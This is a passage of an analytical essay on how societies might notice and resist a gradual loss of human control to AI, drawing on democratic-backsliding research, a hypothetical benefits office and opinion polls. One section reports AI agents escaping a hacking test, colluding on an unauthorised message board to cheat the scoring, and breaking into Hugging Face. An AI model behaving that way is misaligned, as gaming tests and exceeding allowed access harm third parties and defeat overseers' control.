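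American Democrats faced a similar choice. In March 2025, during DOGE's cuts, the party's Senate leader helped Republicans avoid a government shutdown, which infuriated many supporters. In January 2026, immigration agents killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. Democrats then united within days behind a threat to shut down part of the government unless policy changed. The killings gave them a clear event to rally around, which months of administrative changes had not done.

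A ruler's opponents often unite late. Venezuela's opposition agreed on joint candidates and won a supermajority in the legislature in 2015, more than 15 years after Chávez took power. By then the government controlled the Supreme Court, which blocked much of what the new legislature tried to do.

Warning early that a government is breaking the rules can discourage the opposition's own supporters from voting. After Venezuela's opposition called the 2004 recall vote fraudulent, it struggled to persuade its supporters to vote in that year's local elections, since there seems little point in voting if the government steals elections. Turkish opposition politicians privately admit that the contest is very unfair, but publicly insist that they can win. Somer and McCoy think this may have slowed Turkey's democratic decline, though it has not stopped it.

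By Somer and McCoy's count, only four of 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 had returned to their original level of democracy by April 2026. They don't show how much of this failure to recover is due to divisions among democracy's defenders, and a strong government could cause both.

### Why warnings lose their force

People may dismiss a warning because they doubt the source's motives, as with the caseworkers' union, which has jobs to protect. In Miller's 2021 model, voters rely on the opposition to report abuses but know that it might be raising a false alarm. Later work on oversight bodies, such as newspapers, prosecutors and anti-corruption commissions, explains why even an honest watchdog can struggle to overcome this distrust by being careful.

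In this invented example, a leader does something suspicious, which has a one in ten chance of being a real abuse. A watchdog investigates and decides whether to criticise the leader. Voters like the leader's policies, so they will remove the leader only if they think an abuse is more likely than not. The last column shows what happens if voters think there is a 5 per cent chance that the watchdog is malicious and criticises everything.

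| Watchdog's standard | Real abuses it criticises | Innocent acts it criticises | Chance that a criticised act is an abuse, if the watchdog is surely honest | Same, with a 5% chance of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 20% | 31% | 27% |
| Careful | 50% | 2% | 74% | 46% |
| Very strict | 10% | 0.1% | 92% | 24% |

If everyone trusts a watchdog, its warnings are more convincing when it is more cautious about issuing them. But if voters slightly doubt its motives, a very strict standard for speaking out makes its warnings less convincing. An honest watchdog would then rarely speak, so most criticism would come from malicious ones, and voters who hear a warning would suspect a witch-hunt. In the example, no standard gets the voters above 50 per cent, and the leader survives every time.

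There is also a better equilibrium, much as in Weingast's game. If voters always remove a leader whom the watchdog criticises, leaders will avoid even innocent acts that look like abuses. Any suspicious acts that remain are real abuses, so voters are right to believe any criticism, whoever makes it. This deters abuse altogether only if the watchdog catches enough cases, which means more than half if getting away with an abuse is worth as much to the leader as the office itself.

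Richard Nixon faced something like the better equilibrium. His allies worked hard to discredit the press and the congressional investigation into the Watergate break-in, but in July 1973 only 17 per cent of Americans told pollsters that the press was just out to get him. He resigned the following year. Thailand's new anti-corruption commission found that Thaksin Shinawatra had failed to declare assets properly, an offence that could have banned him from politics. Thaksin called it an honest mistake, and his lawyers called the commission biased. Soon after he won the 2001 election by a historic margin, the Constitutional Court acquitted him by eight votes to seven. He remained prime minister until the army overthrew him in 2006.

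## Is there a moment of rule-breaking in AI-driven loss of control?

The accusations against Nixon, Thaksin and Yoon all concerned particular acts that a known rule forbade. A gradual loss of control to AI may not include any such act. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 academic works and concluded that society-wide harms from AI tend to build up over time and rarely have a single source. One of their examples is political messaging that subtly manipulates many people and changes an election result without violating anybody's rights. (They catalogue such risks and do not judge how plausible they are.)

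Three things could be missing, and each would need a different remedy:

1. **A broken rule.** Weingast's game begins with a violation. If everything is lawful, people have nothing to point to.
2. **Common knowledge of the breach.** People have to know that a rule was broken, and also know that others know it.
3. **Someone to deter.** Resistance prevents future breaches only if somebody would behave differently for fear of it.

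### A benefits office over five years

A hypothetical office decides 100,000 disability claims a year, and a caseworker needs 20 minutes for each. The office buys software that recommends decisions. Later it lets the software decide and has a caseworker sign each decision, which takes three minutes. By the fifth year, caseworkers fully check a random 2 per cent of claims, and the other decisions go out unread.

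| Year | Arrangement | Decisions a person signs | Hours of casework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software advises and a caseworker decides | 100,000 | 33,300 |
| 3 | Software decides and a caseworker signs | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | Software decides and caseworkers check a sample | 2,000 | 670 |

A government office can hand decisions to AI without breaking a law. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make benefit decisions, as long as an official is responsible for its operation. Under a statute like that, the office needs only a purchase order, a new workflow and an audit plan to make the change.

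The European Union's data protection law is stricter, giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily, so having a caseworker sign whatever the software recommends might not satisfy the law. But a member state can authorise automated decisions by statute if it adds safeguards, and Britain relaxed its own version of the rule in 2025.

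A law requiring a human signature on every decision would not help much either. The office would first break it in year five, two years after 85 per cent of the casework had passed from humans to AI. The biggest loss of human judgment comes earlier, at a step where humans still sign every decision.

Even if sampling plainly broke the law, claimants would get the same letter as before. The caseworkers and the supplier would know, and a lawyer or two might work it out, but a claimant who heard about it could not tell how many others knew. Disclosure would help with this. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, 76 per cent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. But where sampling is legal, people who learned about it from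 a notice on every letter would have no breach to object to, and they could still disagree about whether a 2 per cent check is enough.

Some deterrence remains. If claimants protested, the minister might bring the caseworkers back, and the manager might hesitate before signing the next contract. But the head of the tax office, who is buying different software for different reasons, may not see the protest as a warning.

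Automated benefits systems sometimes break the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that debts calculated this way were invalid. The breach was in how the scheme calculated debts, so a scheme that replaced as many officials but calculated them correctly would not have committed it.

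### The Hugging Face break-in

AI agents committed an obvious breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents had been using an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick it. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

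All three elements were present once OpenAI had announced the incident on 21 July. Breaking into another company's computers is illegal, the whole industry knew about the break-in, and a court can punish OpenAI even though it can't fine an AI agent.

Officials were able to act together across party lines. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition of states that demanded answers from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November his Democratic counterpart in California, Rob Bonta, went further and sued. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from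 the risky ones. He also accuses the company of unfair competition, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Even here, common knowledge depended on disclosure. Greenblatt notes that the agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the public did not know. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the lawsuit alleges OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. If so, most of these breaches never became events that people could rally around.

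### Does the alarm extend to obedient AI?

An AI system that replaces caseworkers as instructed does none of the things California is suing over. People alarmed by the break-in might still have become more wary of AI in general, and polls provide some evidence of whether they did.

In March, before the incident, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Two months after the incident, the figure was 53 per cent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the later poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents.

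Support for more AI regulation did grow, rising six points between December 2025 and October 2026 to 66 per cent, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The break-in may have contributed, but so may the election campaign and AI executives' public calls for a slowdown.

These polls don't show that people are indifferent to displacement, which seems to worry about as many people as loss of control does. In an Associated Press poll in September, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). One of them, a Minnesota truck driver called Ron Theusch, could picture driverless trucks running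 on the interstate day and night, and said he had no way to control where AI would end up. Theusch has no occasion to join other people in acting on his worry about jobs.

Legislation prompted by fear of rogue AI may not help him. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed a bill to make large developers able to shut their systems down. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before the break-in became public. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the government could order a shutdown after any of four kinds of incident:

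- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Software that refuses 40,000 claims because the office set it to apply stricter criteria falls under none of these. Even the Hugging Face break-in might be disputed, because the bill exempts structured testing and the agents were taking a test when they escaped. A company's lawyers would surely claim the exemption, though it would probably fail because Hugging Face's servers were hardly part of the test.

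Congress could write a broader definition. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also counts serious erosions of civil liberties and competition as harms. That comes closer to gradual disempowerment, but a "serious erosion" is much harder to recognise than a break-in, and honest observers could disagree by years about when it began.

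Making AI more obedient could speed up displacement. A benefits office will be more willing to hand over its claims once it trusts the software to follow instructions. One supporter of the kill switch bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues in its favor that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will "deploy into higher-stakes markets". The bill may still be worth passing, since few people would prefer AI that cannot be switched off. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. People who see disobedience as the danger may worry less once agents follow instructions.

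### Attempts to draw bright lines

Campaigners, legislators and diplomats have tried to set limits on AI in advance, so that people would recognise a breach. A gradual loss of control would not breach most of these limits.

| Attempt | The line | Legal force | Would gradual disempowerment cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Governments should agree on things AI must never do or be used for | None | Mostly not |
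| State personhood laws | AI is not a legal person | Binding in the states that have them | No |
| Nuclear weapons | A human decides whether to use them | National policy and joint statements | No |
| Criminal justice in Virginia | A human takes part in every decision | Binding state law | Only if officials stopped taking part at all |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Not yet settled | None so far | Probably not |

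The Global Call campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on AI red lines, or "do-not-cross" limits, by the end of 2026. According to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), more than 200 prominent people had signed the call by its launch on 22 September 2025, including 10 Nobel laureates as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The deadline is now weeks away, and no such agreement is close.

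The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the choice of lines to governments but suggests some, such as bans on AI that copies itself without permission or that nobody can immediately switch off. These are good candidates for bright lines because each describes a single recognisable act. The call also names mass unemployment among the dangers of AI. Mass unemployment is much closer to gradual disempowerment, but it is difficult to turn into a line because no single redundancy would cross it.

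Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to things like rivers and animals. If a legislature repealed such a law so that software could own land or sue people, the repeal would have a date and a list of votes, and opponents would know what to fight. The benefits office would never need such a repeal, since its software owns nothing and acts in the office's name.

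Personhood laws could matter more in the grimmest scenario, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy. But companies can already buy both for their AI operations. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might even let software control a limited liability company with no human members. The software could then use the company's legal personality without having its own.

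In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress passed a defence act that stated, as policy with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This rule is about as clear as any could be, but it protects only one decision, which people could keep forever while losing influence over taxes, courts and policing. Even then, a president with ten minutes to decide might depend completely on an AI system's account of what the radar shows.

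Virginia's line covers many more decisions. Since 2025 its law has barred any decision on matters such as bail, sentencing or parole without the involvement of a human decision-maker. A court that let software set bail by itself would clearly break this law. But a judge who approved the software's figure in 30 seconds would be involved, so a Virginia courtroom could lawfully operate like the benefits office in year three. The legislature could have required the judge to read the file or give reasons, which would protect judgment better but make compliance harder for outsiders to check.

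On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

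How clear the line is will depend on the wording. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and soldiers and journalists could recognise such weapons in use. A requirement of "appropriate human control" would let each army decide what is appropriate. Neither rule would do much to preserve the restraint that comes from needing many soldiers, because one officer could approve every strike by a fleet of 500 drones. The talks also take place under a convention on conventional weapons that applies to wars but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used armed drones against its own protesters might therefore fall outside the rules, although human rights law would still apply.

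These lines still have some use. Nuclear war is worth preventing whether or not it relates to gradual disempowerment, and drawing the lines gives people some practice in agreeing on limits. But each line protects only a particular act or status, and much can be lost without affecting either, as in the benefits office example.

### A minimum share of human decisions

A legislature could instead limit the total share of decisions made by AI. It might require people to decide at least 30 per cent of benefit claims, or to make a minimum share of the decisions in every large public service.

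A legal floor on the share of claims that people decide would make a gradual decline illegal at a definite point. If the share falls from 100 per cent to 75, 55, 42, 33 and then 27, each step is smaller than the last and none looks alarming, but a floor of 30 per cent makes the final step illegal. Nobody would have to prove bad intent or argue about whether one more contract will lead to others.

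The floor would have to measure the right thing. The benefits office in year three would meet a 100 per cent requirement for signatures, but would fail even a 20 per cent requirement for hours of casework. Offices could also manipulate the count. If software decides 90,000 of 100,000 claims, the human share is 10 per cent. If staff then approve 50,000 changes of address by hand and the office counts those as decisions, the share rises to 40 per cent, though staff have judged no more claims. Counting only the hours spent on disability claims would make the requirement harder to meet with trivial work, but could reward slowness.

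A more basic objection is that people do not rally around arbitrary numbers, and it is hard to say why a threshold should be 30 per cent rather than 25. The EU has a well-known limit on government deficits of 3 per cent of GDP. In November 2003 its finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany for exceeding it, and no crowds came out to defend the limit. Protests over a figure such as 27 per cent of disability claims seem unlikely too.

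But the eight-hour day was also arbitrary, and hundreds of thousands of American workers went on strike for it in May 1886. Seven and a half hours would have been just as defensible, but eight divided the day neatly into work, rest and leisure, and every worker could tell from a clock whether an employer had gone over. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to coordinate often settle on whatever stands out to all of them, even if it has no deeper justification. A 30 per cent floor therefore has a bigger problem than its arbitrariness: no claimant can observe it, because each sees only one decision and the share exists only in the office's records.

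The most obvious limits are "all" and "none", and people already widely agree on these. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers University survey would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. The survey used quotas to sample online volunteers, so its exact figures are less certain than those of a random poll. People agree less on the limits in between. Between 45 and 54 per cent would keep AI out of such decisions altogether, while 34 per cent would let it assist with hiring and 26 per cent with parole. The easiest rule to rally people around would be "a person makes the final call", but the year-three office obeys that rule.

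A numerical limit can still do some good without a crowd to defend it, if a court or regulator will enforce it. In 1970 the US Supreme Court called the traditional jury of twelve a "historical accident" and let Florida use six. In 1978 it refused to let Georgia use five, though it admitted that it saw no clear line between five and six. The court enforced a limit it could not fully justify, but only after letting juries shrink by half. AI regulators are used to arbitrary numbers too. The bill that Biometric Update describes would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could as easily be 50 or 100.

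Legislators could also tie the share to a public act, for example by requiring a named minister to publish the figure on a fixed day each year and to get parliament's approval before letting it fall below the floor. A minister who missed the date or falsified the figure would then be publicly breaking a simple rule and risking their career. Even so, too few people might care, and a parliament that liked the savings could legally lower the floor by a few points every year.

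## Do people stop noticing a gradual loss?

If a parliament lowered the minimum share of claims that people must decide from 30 per cent to 27, then 24, then 21, most voters would probably compare each figure with the one before. Few would compare it with the time when people decided every claim, which younger voters might not know about. This kind of change in what people consider normal is called a shifting baseline, and it leads them to measure each loss against a recent state instead of the original one.

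The idea comes from the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, who argued in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level, so the standard fell along with the stocks. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested this in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers around the Gulf of California. Asked which once-plentiful species had become scarce, old fishers named five times as many as young fishers did.

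Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) describes a related effect, creeping normality ("creeping normalcy" in the book), in which ordinary ups and downs hide a slow trend. As a teenager in the 1950s, Diamond saw snow on the mountaintops of Montana's Big Hole Basin all summer. When he returned in 1998, it had almost gone. Friends who had stayed were less aware of the change than he was, because they compared each summer with the previous few.

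### The frog that jumps out

Healthy frogs try to escape from slowly heated water, although the usual illustration of unnoticed gradual loss is a frog that leaps out of boiling water but sits in a slowly heated pan until it dies. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz warmed frogs gradually. The healthy ones tried to escape at about 25 °C, and only those whose brains he had removed stayed put. A few experimenters in the 1870s reported that much slower heating could keep a healthy frog still, but the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied heat tolerance in amphibians, called the legend entirely incorrect. Frogs warmed by about 1 °C a minute grow increasingly restless and jump out if they can.

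Real frogs are also a poor guide to how people respond to a gradual loss of influence. Hot water hurts a frog however slowly it warmed up, but losing influence may not hurt people at first, especially if incomes are rising.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the frog image in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI takes over abruptly, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption together weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Unlike the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this one ends with an event that everybody would notice, though too late. The argument doesn't depend on inattention, since people can see the harms accumulate and still disagree about how to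 fix them.

Where inattention does matter, it could arise in three ways:

1. **Forgetting between generations.** People who knew the earlier state retire or die, and newcomers start from what they find. An official hired after the claims software arrived has never decided a claim without it.
2. **Getting used to it.** One person lives through the whole change, remembers how things were, and stops remarking on the difference.
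3. **Anchoring on the last step.** A person judges each step by its distance from the previous one, and so approves a series of steps whose total they would have refused.

A good written record of how an office used to work would help against forgetting and anchoring, but it would do little if officials remember and no longer care.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Some of the best evidence on how people get used to a change comes from studying weather. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county each week and compared the counts with local temperatures going back to 1981.

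People tweeted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. But after more than five straight years of the same unusual cold, people in a county tweeted about it no more than usual. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, and especially two to four years earlier. People stopped remarking on unusual heat even sooner, although that estimate is less precise and comes only from humid places.

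Extreme temperatures still bothered people after they had stopped commenting on the weather. To check whether people no longer minded, perhaps because they had bought warmer coats, Moore and colleagues scored the emotional tone of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made their tone more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

When the baseline moves like this, whether people notice a loss depends more on its speed than its size. Suppose the share of benefit claims decided by people falls by 3 percentage points a year, and everyone compares the present with the average of two to eight years ago.

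| Years since the decline began | Actual loss (points) | Loss against the moving baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 60 | 15 |
| 30 | 90 | 15 |

A gradual loss never seems to get any worse, whereas people would notice a quick loss at first and later stop noticing it. The hypothetical benefits office cut its casework hours by 98 per cent in five years. In year five, the average from two to eight years earlier would still be 88 per cent of the original hours. People would compare the remaining 2 per cent with that average and perceive a loss of 86 percentage points, out of an actual loss of 98. By year 13, the whole comparison period would come after the cut, and they would perceive no loss.

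AI may therefore be spreading too fast, at least for now, for shifting baselines to hide the change. Opponents of a rapid change would have some years in which most people still remembered the alternative. It is unclear how many, because nobody has measured a figure for public services like the one Moore and colleagues give for weather. The comparison with weather is also limited, because people feel a cold week directly but claimants can't observe what share of claims a human has read.

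### Auditors, pennies and a failed replication

A well-known experiment on gradual misconduct seemed to show that people judge each step by comparing it with the one before. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) gave 76 people, most of them students, a role similar to an auditor's. In each of 16 rounds, they saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and an estimate of its contents. They could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned 4 per cent of the estimate for signing, but one time in ten the computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if it was too far out.

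For half the participants, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the other half, they stayed near $10 and then jumped to $14 in round 11. Both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, while the other group approved 24 per cent.

Max Bazerman no longer believes this. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the results. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper, and Bazerman never had the raw data. In May 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation into alleged research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes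 tenure and cuts ties* (2025). That investigation concerned other papers, and Gino denies committing fraud.

The 2009 paper can't be used as evidence that observers judge each step against the one before, though one failed replication doesn't prove that they never do. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* even found the opposite effect in people who commit the misconduct themselves. In its four experiments, participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so immediately than when they had already committed minor forms.

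If managers resemble those participants, they might find it easier to automate a whole office with one contract than to do it gradually. Small steps would then succeed for reasons that have little to do with whether people notice them. The authority ratchet, for example, works even when a court notices every step.

### When the bad cases become common

People's standards can also become stricter over time. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies, the first of which used data from 21 Harvard students. Each student looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After the first 200, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had called purple. This happened even when students knew that blue dots would become rarer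 or were paid to be consistent.

The effect extended beyond colours. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening. When clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This evidence of vigilance applies to problems that are becoming rarer, whereas in a gradual loss the bad cases become more common. The most relevant evidence is therefore the fifth study, in which Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common and students became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. By analogy, one more doubtful judicial appointment may look acceptable in a country whose government has already packed several courts, and an unexplained refusal by software may stop looking like a problem once most people have had one. The fifth study used only dots, so applying its result to politics is a guess.

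Human decisions, however, become rarer as automation spreads, so the original result might apply to them, and people might widen their idea of what counts as a human decision. In the benefits office's first year, spending three minutes to sign off on the software's recommendation would have seemed a formality. By year five, when nobody reads 98 per cent of decisions before they go out, a claimant might regard the same sign-off as proper human attention. A law requiring that "a person makes the final call" could lose much of its meaning this way without being amended. This is speculation as far as published research goes, but it would be fairly easy to test.

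The effect of rarity also depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that much earlier research, mostly on visual search, found the opposite of the dot effect, with people missing a higher proportion of targets when targets were rare. A caseworker who checks a 2 per cent sample of decisions, nearly all of them correct, is searching for rare errors and may miss some because they are rare.

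### Voters who notice and stay loyal

Citizens can also notice a loss and still do nothing. *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (Jacob, 2024) describes a survey experiment in Poland that followed the order of real events. Participants first chose between candidates from the Law and Justice party and its liberal rival, the Civic Coalition, and then learned whether their candidate had won. Some who had chosen the winner also learned that the winner had refused to appoint members of another party to the electoral commission. Participants rated this conduct and said how they would vote next time.

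Most voters disapproved, but hardly any stopped supporting the candidate. Better-informed and more liberal voters were more critical, but they too were mostly unwilling to vote the candidate out. Making the loss more visible would not have changed much here, because these voters had just read about it.

American respondents were more willing to remove a governor when they saw a longer series of abuses. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, asked 4,234 adults to imagine a state governor who belonged to their own party and shared their policy views. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to recall the governor. A separate sample had ranked the undemocratic actions by how harmful they seemed, from barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities (the mildest) to proposing to abolish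 the bipartisan election commission (the worst).

Yeung randomly varied the order of the governors' undemocratic acts. Some governors escalated from the mildest act to the worst, some began with the worst and eased off, and some followed an irregular order. A comparison group read about a governor who was controversial but not undemocratic. Most respondents eventually turned against the undemocratic governors, and they did so sooner when the governor began with the worst act than when the acts escalated or came in an irregular order.

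Part of this result could arise even if people don't get used to small abuses. A voter with a fixed limit, who tolerates anything milder than the second-worst act, would turn against the escalating governor at the fifth step and the easing governor at the first, because that is when each first reaches the limit. But fixed limits can't explain the whole result. The same voter would turn against the irregular governor at the third step, well before the escalating one, yet Yeung found that the irregular order could protect a governor about as well as escalation did. Yeung suggests that voters are unsure what the governor intends and wait for more evidence, which is harder to interpret after a mild start.

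People also tend to underrate early steps that make later ones possible. *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton, 2022) found in US survey experiments that citizens saw such "groundwork" as substantially less threatening than the power grabs it allowed. An agency that stops training caseworkers is also laying a kind of groundwork, even if it doesn't intend to.

### Doing less harm than people feared

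A leader can deliberately lower the public's expectations. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato (2023) present a model in which citizens judge a leader partly against what they expected. When a leader challenges a democratic norm, citizens expect worse to follow. If the leader then stops short of the worst, they feel relieved and may reward the leader.

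Some invented numbers illustrate how this could work. Suppose the quality of a country's democracy is 100, and the president threatens to abolish the electoral commission, which would reduce it to 50. Voters see a 60 per cent chance of this and a 40 per cent chance that the president will settle for appointing a few allies, which would reduce it to 90. On average, they expect 66. The president appoints the allies, so democracy is 10 points worse than before but 24 points better than voters expected. If a point of pleasant surprise is worth at least 0.42 points of democracy to them, they end up more satisfied than if the president had neither threatened nor changed the commission.

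Grillo and Prato show that this can happen even when most citizens and most politicians value democracy. It depends on citizens who dislike backsliding, since only they would be relieved when it stopped. It also requires citizens to be unsure what the leader wants, because a threat from a leader everyone trusted would not lower anyone's expectations.

Yeung's experiment seems to count against this strategy, since governors who began with the worst act lost support soonest. But it doesn't test the strategy directly, because those governors went on to commit five more abuses, whereas the leader in Grillo and Prato's model gains by holding back. Respondents could also vote for a recall right after the first abuse, before the governor could relieve them by holding back.

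A minister could use the same method with AI by announcing that software will decide every disability claim, then offering to keep human checks on 2 per cent of them as a concession. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such a minister, and if nobody is managing expectations, they could rise or fall. Warnings about extinction may already have lowered them unintentionally. Many Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival, and compared with that, a slow loss of influence over a government that still pays generous benefits might come as a relief.

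### Are people getting used to AI?

If people were simply getting used to AI, their concern should fall as they use it more. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. It has also tracked how many of them have used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have ever used ChatGPT |
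|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Concern about AI jumped after a sudden and very visible change, then stayed level while AI use nearly doubled. People do not seem to have relaxed since, judging by the 2026 polls from before and after the Hugging Face break-in. One series of surveys, by Gallup and Bentley University, does show some softening. The share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, though most respondents said harm and good were about equal.

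As use of AI has grown, acceptance has not clearly risen and concern has stayed level. The level concern could mean that people got used to each new application of AI as it arrived, so that twice as much of it worries them no more than before. It could also mean that they have found AI helpful and so have no reason to worry more.

These polls also measure people's general mood more than which decisions they would let AI make. The Rutgers University survey did ask about particular decisions, but it was a single survey. Repeating its questions every year would show whether people's limits are moving. Even then, asking people about AI draws their attention to it. The weather study found that people can be unhappy about something and still not talk about it, so the public could be widely hostile to AI companies yet rarely complain about any particular automated decision. Researchers could look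 for that by counting how often people raise such decisions unprompted, in letters to their representatives or appeals against a refusal.

### Showing a slow change as yes or no

How officials publish a slow trend may affect whether people react to it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

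On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake data rated it 7.5. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures. A smaller experiment with records from five real lakes gave a similar result, with averages of 6.7 and 7.8.

Liu and colleagues think part of the reason is an illusion. In a further experiment with 398 people, 73 per cent of those who saw yes-or-no data reported a sudden shift in the pattern, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The data contained no such shift. People who thought they saw one also rated the impact of climate change higher.

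To keep a slow loss of human control visible, a government could publish a yes-or-no measure alongside the percentages. For example, the benefits office could switch off its software for one day each year and record whether staff could decide that day's claims without it. Results such as yes, yes, yes, no, yes, no, no would be easier to grasp than a column of falling casework hours. They would also show whether the office could still do without the software, which matters in itself.

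Relying on an illusion to inform people could also mislead them. Each yes-or-no result would be true, but readers might conclude that the office had lost its skills suddenly, and blame whoever was in charge that year for a decline that began under somebody else. Publishing the casework hours next to the results would reduce that risk. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues measured what people thought immediately after seeing a graph, and Jacob's Polish voters disapproved of their candidate without changing their vote. The office would also have an incentive to hold its test on a quiet day, so an outside auditor would have to choose the date.

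## Can people mobilize without someone to blame?

A yes-or-no graph may make people care about a slow loss but lead them to blame whoever was in charge in the year it seemed to begin. With gradual disempowerment, people might find nobody to blame at all. That suggests a simple argument for pessimism:

1. People act together against a harm only when they can blame someone for it.
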